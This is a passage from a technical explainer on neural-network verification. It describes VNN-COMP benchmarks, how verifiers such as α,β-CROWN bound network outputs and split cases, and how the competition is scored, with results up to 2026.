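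To build a region, the proposers took a positive sentence and produced variants with the same meaning. They changed characters and words, and had another language model rephrase whole sentences. The region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants, and the network must classify every point in it as positive. Tools proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

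### Predictions that are numbers

NN4Sys contains 11 networks for computer systems, with 33,000 to 37 million parameters. Two are learned indexes, which take a record's key and predict where a database stores the record. Each query checks whether the predicted positions for a range of keys stay within a permitted range, to limit the error. Four other networks estimate how many records a database search will return, and five choose the quality of streamed video. Some of their queries check monotonicity.

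These networks only partly match the ones that engineers would use. A learned index normally consists of several small networks, and the output of the first determines which one runs next. Verifiers cannot easily handle that selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. The 194 proofs therefore do not apply to the original design.

Collins RUL comes from Collins Aerospace. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. They have 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. In the robustness queries, between 2 and 16 of the readings vary by 5 to 40 per cent, and the estimate must not change too much. Other queries check monotonicity around a given point, or require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in their expected ranges. Tools proved 45 of the 62 queries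 and found counterexamples for the other 17.

### Finding an object in an image

The YOLO benchmark uses a reduced version of a well-known object detector. An object detector labels each object in an image and marks where it is, whereas a classifier gives the whole image one label. The network takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, divides it into 169 cells and proposes five bounding boxes for each cell. It therefore returns 845 boxes with their positions, labels and confidence scores.

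The region allows small changes to the image. The property holds if at least one of the 845 bounding boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This requirement is fairly weak, because a false alarm elsewhere in the image does not violate it. Tools proved up to 66 of the 72 queries and found no counterexamples. The published size of the network is unreliable, because Ladner and colleagues list 22,000 to 37 million parameters but at most 308 inputs in the same row of their table.

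### Conditions built into the network

Some requirements need calculations that VNN-LIB cannot express. The usual solution is to add layers to the network that do these calculations, so that the query only compares the result with a number.

The power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, is the clearest case. Grid operators regularly solve an optimisation problem to decide how much power each plant should generate. A network can predict the solution from the demand for power, but its prediction may break the laws of physics or overload a line. On a line without losses, for example, the power flow is

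P = k·V₁·V₂·sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, θ₁ and θ₂ are their phase angles, and k depends on the line. The power arriving at each point in the grid must equal the power leaving it. A prediction of voltages and angles can therefore look plausible and still be impossible.

VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine, so the proposers built a network in two parts. The first predicts the solution using only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. The second calculates how badly the prediction violates each constraint, using sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. The constraints concern power balance, line limits, generator output and voltages. For a range of demands around a case with a known solution, the query checks whether the worst violation can exceed a set tolerance. The nine networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 queries.

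The same method can also fit a property to a tool with limited features. The MATLAB function in the ACAS Xu example can only check whether one class always wins. For property 2, MathWorks added layers that find the largest of the other four scores, using the identity

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

The extended network has two outputs, the score for "clear of conflict" and the largest of the other scores. Property 2 holds if the second output is always larger than the first.

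But part of the requirement is now in the network file, where a mistake is harder to notice than in a short list of inequalities. The verifier also has to support the added functions. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, supports only ReLU activations and did not enter the ml4acopf benchmark.

### Does the region match the intended meaning?

A region can differ from the intended set of inputs in two ways, and many regions differ in both. If a region contains inputs that cannot occur, a counterexample may be irrelevant, but an unsat verdict still holds for the inputs in the region that can occur. If a region leaves out inputs that can occur, an unsat verdict does not apply to them.

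A pixel box allows every colour value to change independently, so nearly all the images in it contain a faint random pattern that no camera would produce. The best argument for including these images is that an attacker could calculate such a pattern on purpose. The box is also easy to write down and easy for a verifier to use. But it omits some ordinary changes. Brightening a photograph by two steps out of 255 takes it outside the ViT region, so a proof of robustness doesn't cover the brighter photograph. Moving most pictures sideways by one pixel also takes them outside the region.

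A larger box would include more of these changes, but networks trained for larger boxes are less accurate and can be proved robust on fewer images. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses networks that their developer trained to be easier to prove robust. On CIFAR-10, one of them classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust to changes of 2/255 on 66.0 per cent. The developer trained another network of the same design for changes of 8/255, which is still only about 3 per cent of the full range. That network classified 57.2 per cent of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust to changes of 8/255 on 35.5 per cent.

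It is also unclear why every image should have a box of the same size. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one ACAS Xu network. Three were robust to changes of 0.1, while the other two stopped being robust somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. The team concluded that people would have to set acceptable limits for each input separately.

MetaRoom is meant to test whether a robot still recognises an object after its camera moves slightly, by around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Its proposers simulated the movement and used the lowest and highest value of each pixel as the bounds of the input region. This turned a movement described by one number into 5,376 independent ranges. The resulting box contains the images from the simulated movement, but also a vast number that match no camera position. The 93 queries that tools proved therefore hold for the simulated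 movement too. The six counterexamples would need another check to see whether the camera could produce those images.

Boxes around sentence embeddings raise more serious doubts, because a counterexample may correspond to no sentence at all, or to one with a different meaning. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and three variants of a sentence landed at (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). The smallest box around them runs from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first dimension and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. It contains the corner (0.3, 0.5), where there is no variant. A box with 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and almost all of them are far from any variant.

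The safeNLP boxes can also miss relevant sentences, because a user may ask the question in a wording that the proposers did not generate and whose embedding falls outside them. The query covers only the small classifier, not where Sentence-BERT will place a new sentence. The proposers chose boxes because they are efficient to compute with and fit the variants better than a cube of fixed size around one sentence. These are good reasons for a benchmark, but an unsat verdict is far from a guarantee that a chatbot will recognise the question.

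The power-grid benchmark's proposers concede that their changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws. Using a generative model avoids many of the impossible inputs, but the verification result then depends on what that model can generate. For example, if it never produces foggy images, a proof about its images does not cover fog.

### How filtering shapes a benchmark

Proposers usually remove some queries before the competition, because easy queries do not separate good verifiers from weak ones and the rules limit the total time for each benchmark. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that CROWN, a fast method without case splitting, could already prove robust. They kept some queries with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

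The effect is visible in the results of SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and an improved version of it. It found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries but proved none, although the lack of a graphics processor may have contributed. On the malware benchmark MalBeWare, it solved 149 of 150 queries. Because this kind of filtering removes the easiest cases, the share of queries that a tool proves does not estimate how often the network is robust.

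The ViT proposers removed easy proofs too, along with images for which projected gradient descent found a counterexample in 1,000 attempts. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool proved 123. No other tool found a counterexample to contradict ACT, but the filter had made counterexamples hard to find, so the results can't establish whether ACT is right.

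Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the α,β-CROWN team found an error in another verifier, Marabou, on the vision transformers. The optimisation software that Marabou used could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

No tool found a valid counterexample for any of the 484 queries in the ViT, NN4Sys, YOLO and VGGNet16 benchmarks, so a program that answered unsat to every query would have lost no points on them.

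Filtering can also change what a property means. In ml4acopf, the tolerance for violations should depend on what a grid can withstand. The proposers adjusted both the tolerance and the range of demands according to whether projected gradient descent easily found a counterexample. This makes the queries better tests of verifiers, but a proof shows that the violation stays below a threshold chosen partly to make the query difficult.

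Challenging Certified Training favours hard cases more than any other benchmark, and its proposer documents the selection well. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5 per cent timed out. For each of six networks, he then chose ten queries, three of which had timed out, so unsolved cases make up 30 per cent of the benchmark.

ReluSplitter makes queries harder by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more nodes that can be either active or inactive within the input region. A verifier then has more cases to consider. A query's difficulty therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes.

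### Systems that change over time

Four benchmarks, with 202 of the 3,618 queries, concern systems that change over time. LinearizeNN compares simpler formulas with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a controlled drone, and cersyve checks safety certificates for control tasks. The fourth, a new adaptive cruise control benchmark, has 50 queries. All 202 queries concern a fixed calculation from inputs to outputs, and none follows a system continuously through time. A proof about ACAS Xu likewise covers only the advice at one moment, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice prevents a collision. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for networks that control moving systems, which had 12 benchmarks and four tools in 2026 (Sasaki et al., 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*).

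## How do the tools answer a query?

If the initial search for a counterexample finds none, most verifiers compute limits on the network's outputs. If those limits are too loose, the verifiers split the query into smaller cases and try again.

In the two-neuron network, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The inputs to the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, so y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The three claims are that y stays below 1.5, below 2.5 and below 3.5.

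### Searching for a counterexample

To find a counterexample to "y stays below 1.5", gradient search calculates how y responds to a small change in each input and moves the inputs in the direction that raises y. At (0.2, 0) both nodes are active and y equals 2·x1, so the search increases x1 and leaves x2 unchanged. After a few steps it reaches the counterexample (1, 0), so the verdict is sat.

The result of the search can depend on where it starts. At (−0.5, 0), both nodes are inactive and small changes to the inputs leave y at 0, so the search has no direction to follow. The same is true of a quarter of the square, so tools usually start from several points.

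This works well on many image classifiers. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on four sets of image queries, and the tool's gradient search found the counterexample in all 307 queries that ended in sat. For the claims with limits 2.5 and 3.5, no counterexample exists, so the tool has to prove a limit on y.

### From intervals to straight lines

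The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation, which passes a lowest and a highest value through each layer. Here z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct, but they settle none of the three claims. The upper bound of 4 is twice the true maximum because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent, when in fact h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1).

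CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, preserves some of this link by using straight lines. Suppose a node's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The node is then *unstable*, meaning that it could be active or inactive. The straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of this range lies above it everywhere in between:

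ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is z/2 + 1. Using this line for both nodes gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This proves that y stays below 3.5 but doesn't settle whether it stays below 2.5.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces the ReLUs in the last hidden layer with lines, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. To find an upper limit on the output, it uses a line above the ReLU where the node's weight is positive and a line below it where the weight is negative. The final expression is linear, so its maximum over a box is easy to calculate. Each line depends on l and u, which CROWN finds the same way, one layer at a time.

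Zhang and colleagues' program took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 nodes. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

### Choosing better lines

For an unstable node, the line below the ReLU can be α·z for any slope α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) ≥ α·z for every such α. The best slope depends on the rest of the network.

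Suppose the last layer of our network calculated h1 − h2 instead of the sum. The maximum would be 2, at (1, 1). The upper limit now needs a line above h1 and a line below h2:

h1 − h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − α·(x1 − x2)

With α = 1, the right-hand side can reach 3. With α = 0.5, it simplifies to x2 + 1, which is at most 2, the exact answer.

α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient descent. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced it as a way to tighten bounds quickly on graphics processors. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the steps. The program starts with intervals for every layer and a slope for every unstable node. In each round, it calculates the bound, adjusts all the slopes to improve it, and resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. Each round requires another full pass through the network. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid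 bound, so the result is sound even if the program stops early.

Better slopes don't help with the original claim, because both nodes have positive weights, so the upper limit on y uses no lower lines. Interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound but incomplete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes. To prove "y stays below 2.5", we need to split the query.

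### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a query into cases, bounds each case separately, and divides again any case that it cannot settle. We can start with the sign of z1. If z1 is negative, h1 is 0 and only h2 contributes to y. If z1 is zero or positive, h1 equals x1 + x2 exactly, and the bound becomes

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

This can still reach 3, so this case needs another split, on the sign of z2. Three cases remain:

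| Case | Limit on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| z1 < 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |

All three stay below 2.5, so the verdict is unsat. There are three cases rather than four because the first needed no second split. On a large network, stopping early can avoid very many cases. If the tool splits every unstable node, no approximation remains and it can settle each case exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

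The conditions that define a case also restrict the inputs, but CROWN cannot use these restrictions. Suppose y had to stay above −0.5. When both nodes are active, y equals 2·x1, and its lowest value over the whole square is −2. But in this case z1 and z2 are both nonnegative and z1 + z2 = 2·x1, so neither x1 nor y can be negative.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include these conditions by giving each one a multiplier β that is zero or positive. In our case, β1·z1 + β2·z2 cannot be negative, so subtracting it from y leaves a valid lower limit:

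y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

With both multipliers equal to 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the requirement holds. The program adjusts the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. It can also use the multipliers to show that a case contains no inputs. Linear programming can handle the same conditions but is hard to run on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues report that their method was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

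### Splitting inputs or splitting nodes

A tool can also divide the input region. To prove "y stays below 2.5", we can cut the square at x1 = 0 and recalculate the lines for each half. This shows that y is at most 4/3 in the left half, but the upper bound for the right half is 8/3, which is still too high. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, which completes the proof with three boxes.

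The result depends on which input the tool splits. Cutting the square at x2 = 0 instead leaves a limit of 8/3 in both halves, so neither half is settled.

Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. Smaller boxes make the lines fit better at every node at once, and the method works for any activation function. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN uses input splitting for control problems, processing tens of thousands of boxes at the same time on a graphics processor. The method is impractical for an image with 3,072 inputs, because cutting every input once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

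Node splitting suits these larger inputs better because a small change to an image leaves many nodes stable, and the tool only has to split the unstable ones. It also must finish eventually, because n unstable nodes give at most 2ⁿ cases. Input splitting has no such limit and may need extremely small boxes when the true maximum is close to the threshold.

Several tools therefore use both input splitting and node splitting. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and nodes on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at the same time.

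### Removing inputs that are already safe

An inconclusive bound can still rule out part of the input region. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 means that y can reach 2.5 only where x1 is at least 0.5. The rest of the square is safe, so the tool can discard it.

In what remains, z1 and z2 range from −0.5 to 2, and the line above each ReLU becomes 0.8·z + 0.4. Adding the two upper bounds gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves "y stays below 2.5" without splitting.

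*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds this idea to α,β-CROWN in two forms. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box, as in the example. This takes little compute, but some conditions don't shrink the box. For instance, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 removes half of the square, yet x1 and x2 can each still take any value from −1 to 1. *Complete clipping* uses the condition itself when it recalculates the limits on a node. Over the whole square, the lowest value of 2·x1 + x2 is −3, but with this condition it is −1.

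The table shows how the two forms of clipping performed on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits inputs. The relaxed clipping results use an improved version that clips after each split instead of before. The LSNC benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers.

| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Seconds, no clipping | Seconds, relaxed | Seconds, complete |
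|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 | 98 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 281 | 150 | 169 |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 | 1,166 | 2,846 |

The number of cases is a poor guide to running time. On LSNC, the number of cases fell by 96 per cent, but the running time fell by only about a quarter. On NN4Sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took almost twice as long, because it does more work on each case.

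Clipping can save much more time on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues report that it cut the time for a task about balancing a pole on a cart from 1,602 seconds to 142. A task with a simulated drone had not finished after three days without clipping, but took about 22 hours with complete clipping.

### Cutting planes and learned conflicts

A tool can also reuse what it learns in one case to settle others. Take the left-hand box from the VNN-LIB example, where x1 lies between −1 and −0.5. Either node can be active there, but both cannot be active together, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is negative. If r1 and r2 equal 1 for an active node and 0 for an inactive one, then

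r1 + r2 ≤ 1

A *cutting plane* is an extra condition that every real input satisfies but some points allowed by the approximation do not, so adding one can tighten a bound while keeping it sound. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) was the first work to combine bound propagation with general cutting planes, which it obtained from a separate optimisation program. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cutting planes from cases that the search has already proved safe.

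The gains can be substantial. On one CIFAR-10 network in Zhou and colleagues' tests, β-CROWN proved 42.0 per cent of the images robust, the 2022 method 47.5 per cent and BICCOS 48.0 per cent. The maximum possible was 53.0 per cent. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, BICCOS proved 121 queries without clipping and 131 with it.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, takes a similar idea from programs that solve logical formulas. When a combination of active and inactive nodes proves impossible, it records the combination as a *conflict* and skips every later case that contains it. Shorter conflicts are more useful because they exclude more cases. Ten nodes have 1,024 possible patterns, and a conflict that fixes all ten excludes one of them, while a conflict that fixes only two nodes excludes 256. In the verifier Marabou, *PICID* (2025) shortens conflicts by examining the proof that a case is impossible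 and keeping only the splits the proof depends on.

Davis and Wu look for such facts before the search begins. Their program fixes each unstable node as active, then as inactive, and checks what this implies for the other nodes. In the left-hand box, fixing h1 as active means x2 is at least 0.5, so z2 is at most −1 and h2 must be inactive. The program stores these implications and uses them to discard cases and shorten conflicts.

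With this addition, Marabou proved 124 ACAS Xu queries instead of 99, and 137 queries about handwritten digits instead of 102. On safeNLP it proved 24 more queries but found 21 fewer counterexamples, probably because the search visited the cases in a different order. α,β-CROWN gained only nine proofs across the four sets of image queries.

Engineers often run a series of similar queries on one network, for example to find how much an image can change before its label changes. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse conflicts from earlier queries. This is sound if the new input region lies inside the old one and the new unsafe set lies inside the old unsafe set. For example, the conflict in our left-hand box also holds in any smaller box within it, but not in the full square, where both nodes are active at (1, 0).

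They tested this in Marabou by searching for the largest safe change to each of 1,000 digit images. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and Marabou finished 185 images within the time limit, up from 160. On 491 queries from a spacecraft-docking problem, where the program repeatedly split the input region, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. Each split produces smaller regions inside the old one, so every conflict remains valid.

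### Looking ahead before a split

A poor split, such as cutting x2 in our example, leaves two cases almost as hard as the original. Most tools choose splits with a quick estimate. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead try out a short list of candidates, with a further split after each, before choosing one.

Their Marabou version counts how many other nodes become stable on each side of a split. If the numbers are a and b, the basic score is

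a·b/(a + b + 1)

A split that settles nine nodes on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while a split that settles five on each side scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the tool has to finish both sides.

These trials take time, so the program uses them only near the start of the search, where a bad choice matters most. They can still slow down easy queries. One easy query went from 0.22 seconds to 2.48 with the trials, while a hard one went from 538 seconds to 66.

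The paper's headline figure of up to 57 per cent more solved queries comes from one benchmark in Marabou, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. The improvement was useful but much smaller in α,β-CROWN, which already had a simpler form of lookahead. There, the new method solved two more queries across six benchmarks and was 15 to 24 per cent faster on queries that needed branch and bound.

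### Zonotopes, star sets and integer programming

CORA and PyRAT carry sets forward through the network instead of working backwards from the output. They mainly use *zonotopes*, sets in which each value is a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Sharing variables preserves links between nodes. For each unstable ReLU, a standard method adds a new variable to cover the error. In our network, this gives

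h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
h2 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

where e3 and e4 are the new variables. Their sum is x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, so y lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches CROWN's, while the lower limit is worse than the 0 from simple intervals. In return, the calculations consist mostly of adding and multiplying lists of numbers, which a graphics processor can do for many sets at once. CORA also repeatedly narrows the input region around the inputs that might be unsafe.

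The tools nnenum and NNV use *star sets*, which can also include linear conditions on the shared variables, so the tools can calculate the outputs exactly. At each unstable node, the tool splits the star into an active part and an inactive part and adds the matching condition to each. Our network produces four stars, one for each row of the table in the first section. Linear programming then finds the largest y in each star.

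An exact calculation can also return every counterexample instead of just one. For "y stays below 1.5", the counterexamples with both nodes active are all the points in that star where x1 is at least 0.75. The number of stars can double at every unstable node, so both tools try approximations first. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV starts with random simulations, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and finally uses the exact method where possible.

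Mixed-integer programming writes each unstable node as a set of linear conditions with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a node in our network, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2·a, h ≤ z + 2·(1 − a)

The conditions force h to equal z when a is 1 and to be 0 when a is 0. A general-purpose optimisation program can then find the maximum of y. Such programs first allow a to take fractional values. Adding the last two conditions then gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the same line that CROWN uses. This approach is exact but becomes slow as the number of unstable nodes grows. α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN to keep the ranges narrow.

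Tools increasingly combine methods from several of these families. Vibecheck, for example, uses zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and optimised slopes with its own branch-and-bound program.

### Tools that offer less than a proof

SuperSimple is incomplete by design, but completeness also depends on the network's activation functions. Branch and bound on nodes can settle any ReLU query because each half of a ReLU is a straight line. A sigmoid stays curved no matter how many times a tool splits it, so some approximation error always remains and the search may never finish.

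NNV and n2v also have a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It uses conformal inference, a statistical method that runs the network on sample inputs and adds a margin to the results. For a new input drawn the same way, the output will stay within the margin with at least a stated probability. This mode scales better to large networks than set calculations do, but it allows rare exceptions, such as the inputs that violate "y stays below 1.99" in the running example.

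## How is VNN-COMP run and scored, and what have recent editions shown?

VNN-COMP runs the competing tools on the same queries, using rented machines of equal cost, and ranks them by how many queries they answer correctly within the time limits. Wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. α,β-CROWN came first in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

### From proposal to results

One cycle takes about five months. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) went out in February and listed a rules meeting on 2 April, a deadline for new benchmarks on 8 May, a vote on the benchmarks on 29 May and a deadline for tools on 30 June. By mid-July, 11 teams had submitted 13 tools, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July.

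People can propose a benchmark without entering a tool, but only teams that enter one can vote. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of those teams vote for it, and into the extended track if it gets at least one vote. Each track has its own ranking. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245 queries.

Each team supplies scripts that install its tool and run it on a single query, so the organisers can automate the evaluation. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, teams had to lock their tools' settings before the final queries became public. They could therefore adapt a tool to a benchmark, but not to its exact queries.

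The organisers rent the machines from Amazon's cloud service. Each team chooses one of three types:

| Processor cores (virtual) | Memory | Graphics processor | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |
| 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each query, and these limits may total at most six hours per benchmark. The safeNLP benchmark divides its six hours among 1,080 queries with a limit of 20 seconds each, while VGGNet16 has 18 queries with an average limit of 20 minutes. Two benchmarks in the 2026 regular track exceeded six hours, LinearizeNN with 15 hours and ml4acopf with 11.5. A tool that used all the time available in both tracks would run for just over six days.

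Some tools take longer to start than others, so the organisers measure start-up time on tiny networks and adjust the time limits to account for it. In 2026, start-up times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT.

### How the points work

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 points for a wrong one. It gets no points for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". For each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool scores 100. A tool's final score is the sum of its benchmark scores, with negative scores counted as 0.

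Suppose there are two benchmarks, A with 100 queries and B with 10, and three tools.

| | Tool P | Tool Q | Tool R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and wrong answers | 80 and 0 | 60 and 0 | 95 and 3 |
| A: points | 800 | 600 | 500 |
| A: score | 100 | 75 | 62.5 |
| B: right and wrong answers | 4 and 0 | 8 and 0 | 9 and 1 |
| B: points | 40 | 80 | −60 |
| B: score | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Total score | 150 | 175 | 62.5 |
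| Queries solved | 84 | 68 | 104 |

The ranking by score is the reverse of the ranking by queries solved. Tool R solves the most queries but comes last because each wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. Tool Q solves the fewest but wins because the two benchmarks carry equal weight, which makes a query in B count much more than one in A. In the 2026 competition, one query in the 12-query cersyve benchmark counted as much as 90 safeNLP queries.

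Speed doesn't affect the score as long as the tool meets the time limit. On the first ACAS Xu query, α,β-CROWN took 2.4 seconds and NNV took 98, and each earned 10 points. A benchmark's proposer can reward speed by setting short time limits. The CORA team did this in its own benchmark, which allows 30 seconds per query on average.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that answered sat has to supply a valid counterexample, and otherwise the unsat answer stands. This affects the incentive to guess. Suppose a tool answers unsat without a proof, and c is the probability that another tool finds a valid counterexample. On average, the guess earns

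10·(1 − c) − 150·c

points, which is positive if c is below 1/16, or about 6 per cent. The penalty is therefore a good deterrent where counterexamples are easy to find, and a weak one on filtered benchmarks such as ViT.

Because scores are scaled to the best tool, one tool's doubtful answers can also lower every other tool's score. On ViT, ACT's unconfirmed proofs gave it a score of 100 and reduced α,β-CROWN's to 61.5. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100.

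Something similar happened on CIFAR-100 in 2025, when NNV reported 190 proofs and scored 100. Kaulen and colleagues also published a second ranking, which accepted counterexamples that missed the unsafe set by a tiny margin. In that ranking, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong. Its CIFAR-100 score fell to 0, and α,β-CROWN's score rose from 67.9 to 100.

These point values have applied since 2023. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers increased the penalty that year and stopped giving extra points for speed. In 2026, the organisers introduced VNN-LIB 2.0 and stricter checks on counterexamples. They also published the software that runs the competition, so teams can test their tools on their own servers.

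### The 2026 results

The table shows the regular track, as reported by Ladner and colleagues. The last column also includes sat answers without a valid counterexample.

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
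| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the queries and had the best score, sometimes jointly, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also solved all 245 queries in the extended track, where it scored 600, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

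Vibecheck came second even though it was new. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They were already experts, and their older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. Vibecheck finished only 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN, and 38.9 of those points came from the traffic sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN solved 36 queries and Vibecheck solved 22.

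SuperSimple solved 46 per cent of the regular track's queries using basic methods, which makes its result a useful baseline for judging the others.

The penalty for wrong answers affected the rankings. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 queries and Vibecheck 53, but one wrong answer left α,β-CROWN with 440 points to Vibecheck's 530. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT solved 963 queries but gave 86 wrong answers, so it ended with −3,270 points and a score of 0. If those 86 had been timeouts, it would have scored about 89 on safeNLP and narrowly overtaken PyRAT for third place.

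Agate came last because, according to its developer, a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it produced. He has since fixed the bug.

### Earlier editions

The organisers standardised the machines in 2021, then introduced a common counterexample format and fully automatic runs in 2022. They added the division into two tracks in 2024.

| Edition | Tools ranked | Benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
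|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 10 scored, 4 unscored | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 regular, 9 extended | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 regular, 6 extended | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |

Eight teams entered in 2025, but one withdrew during the evaluation. These are the results of the regular track that year, using the ranking that required counterexamples to violate the property exactly:

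| Tool | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 |

The second ranking gave α,β-CROWN the maximum of 1,600 and put nnenum ahead of NNV, but left the top four in the same order.

### Does a higher total mean better methods?

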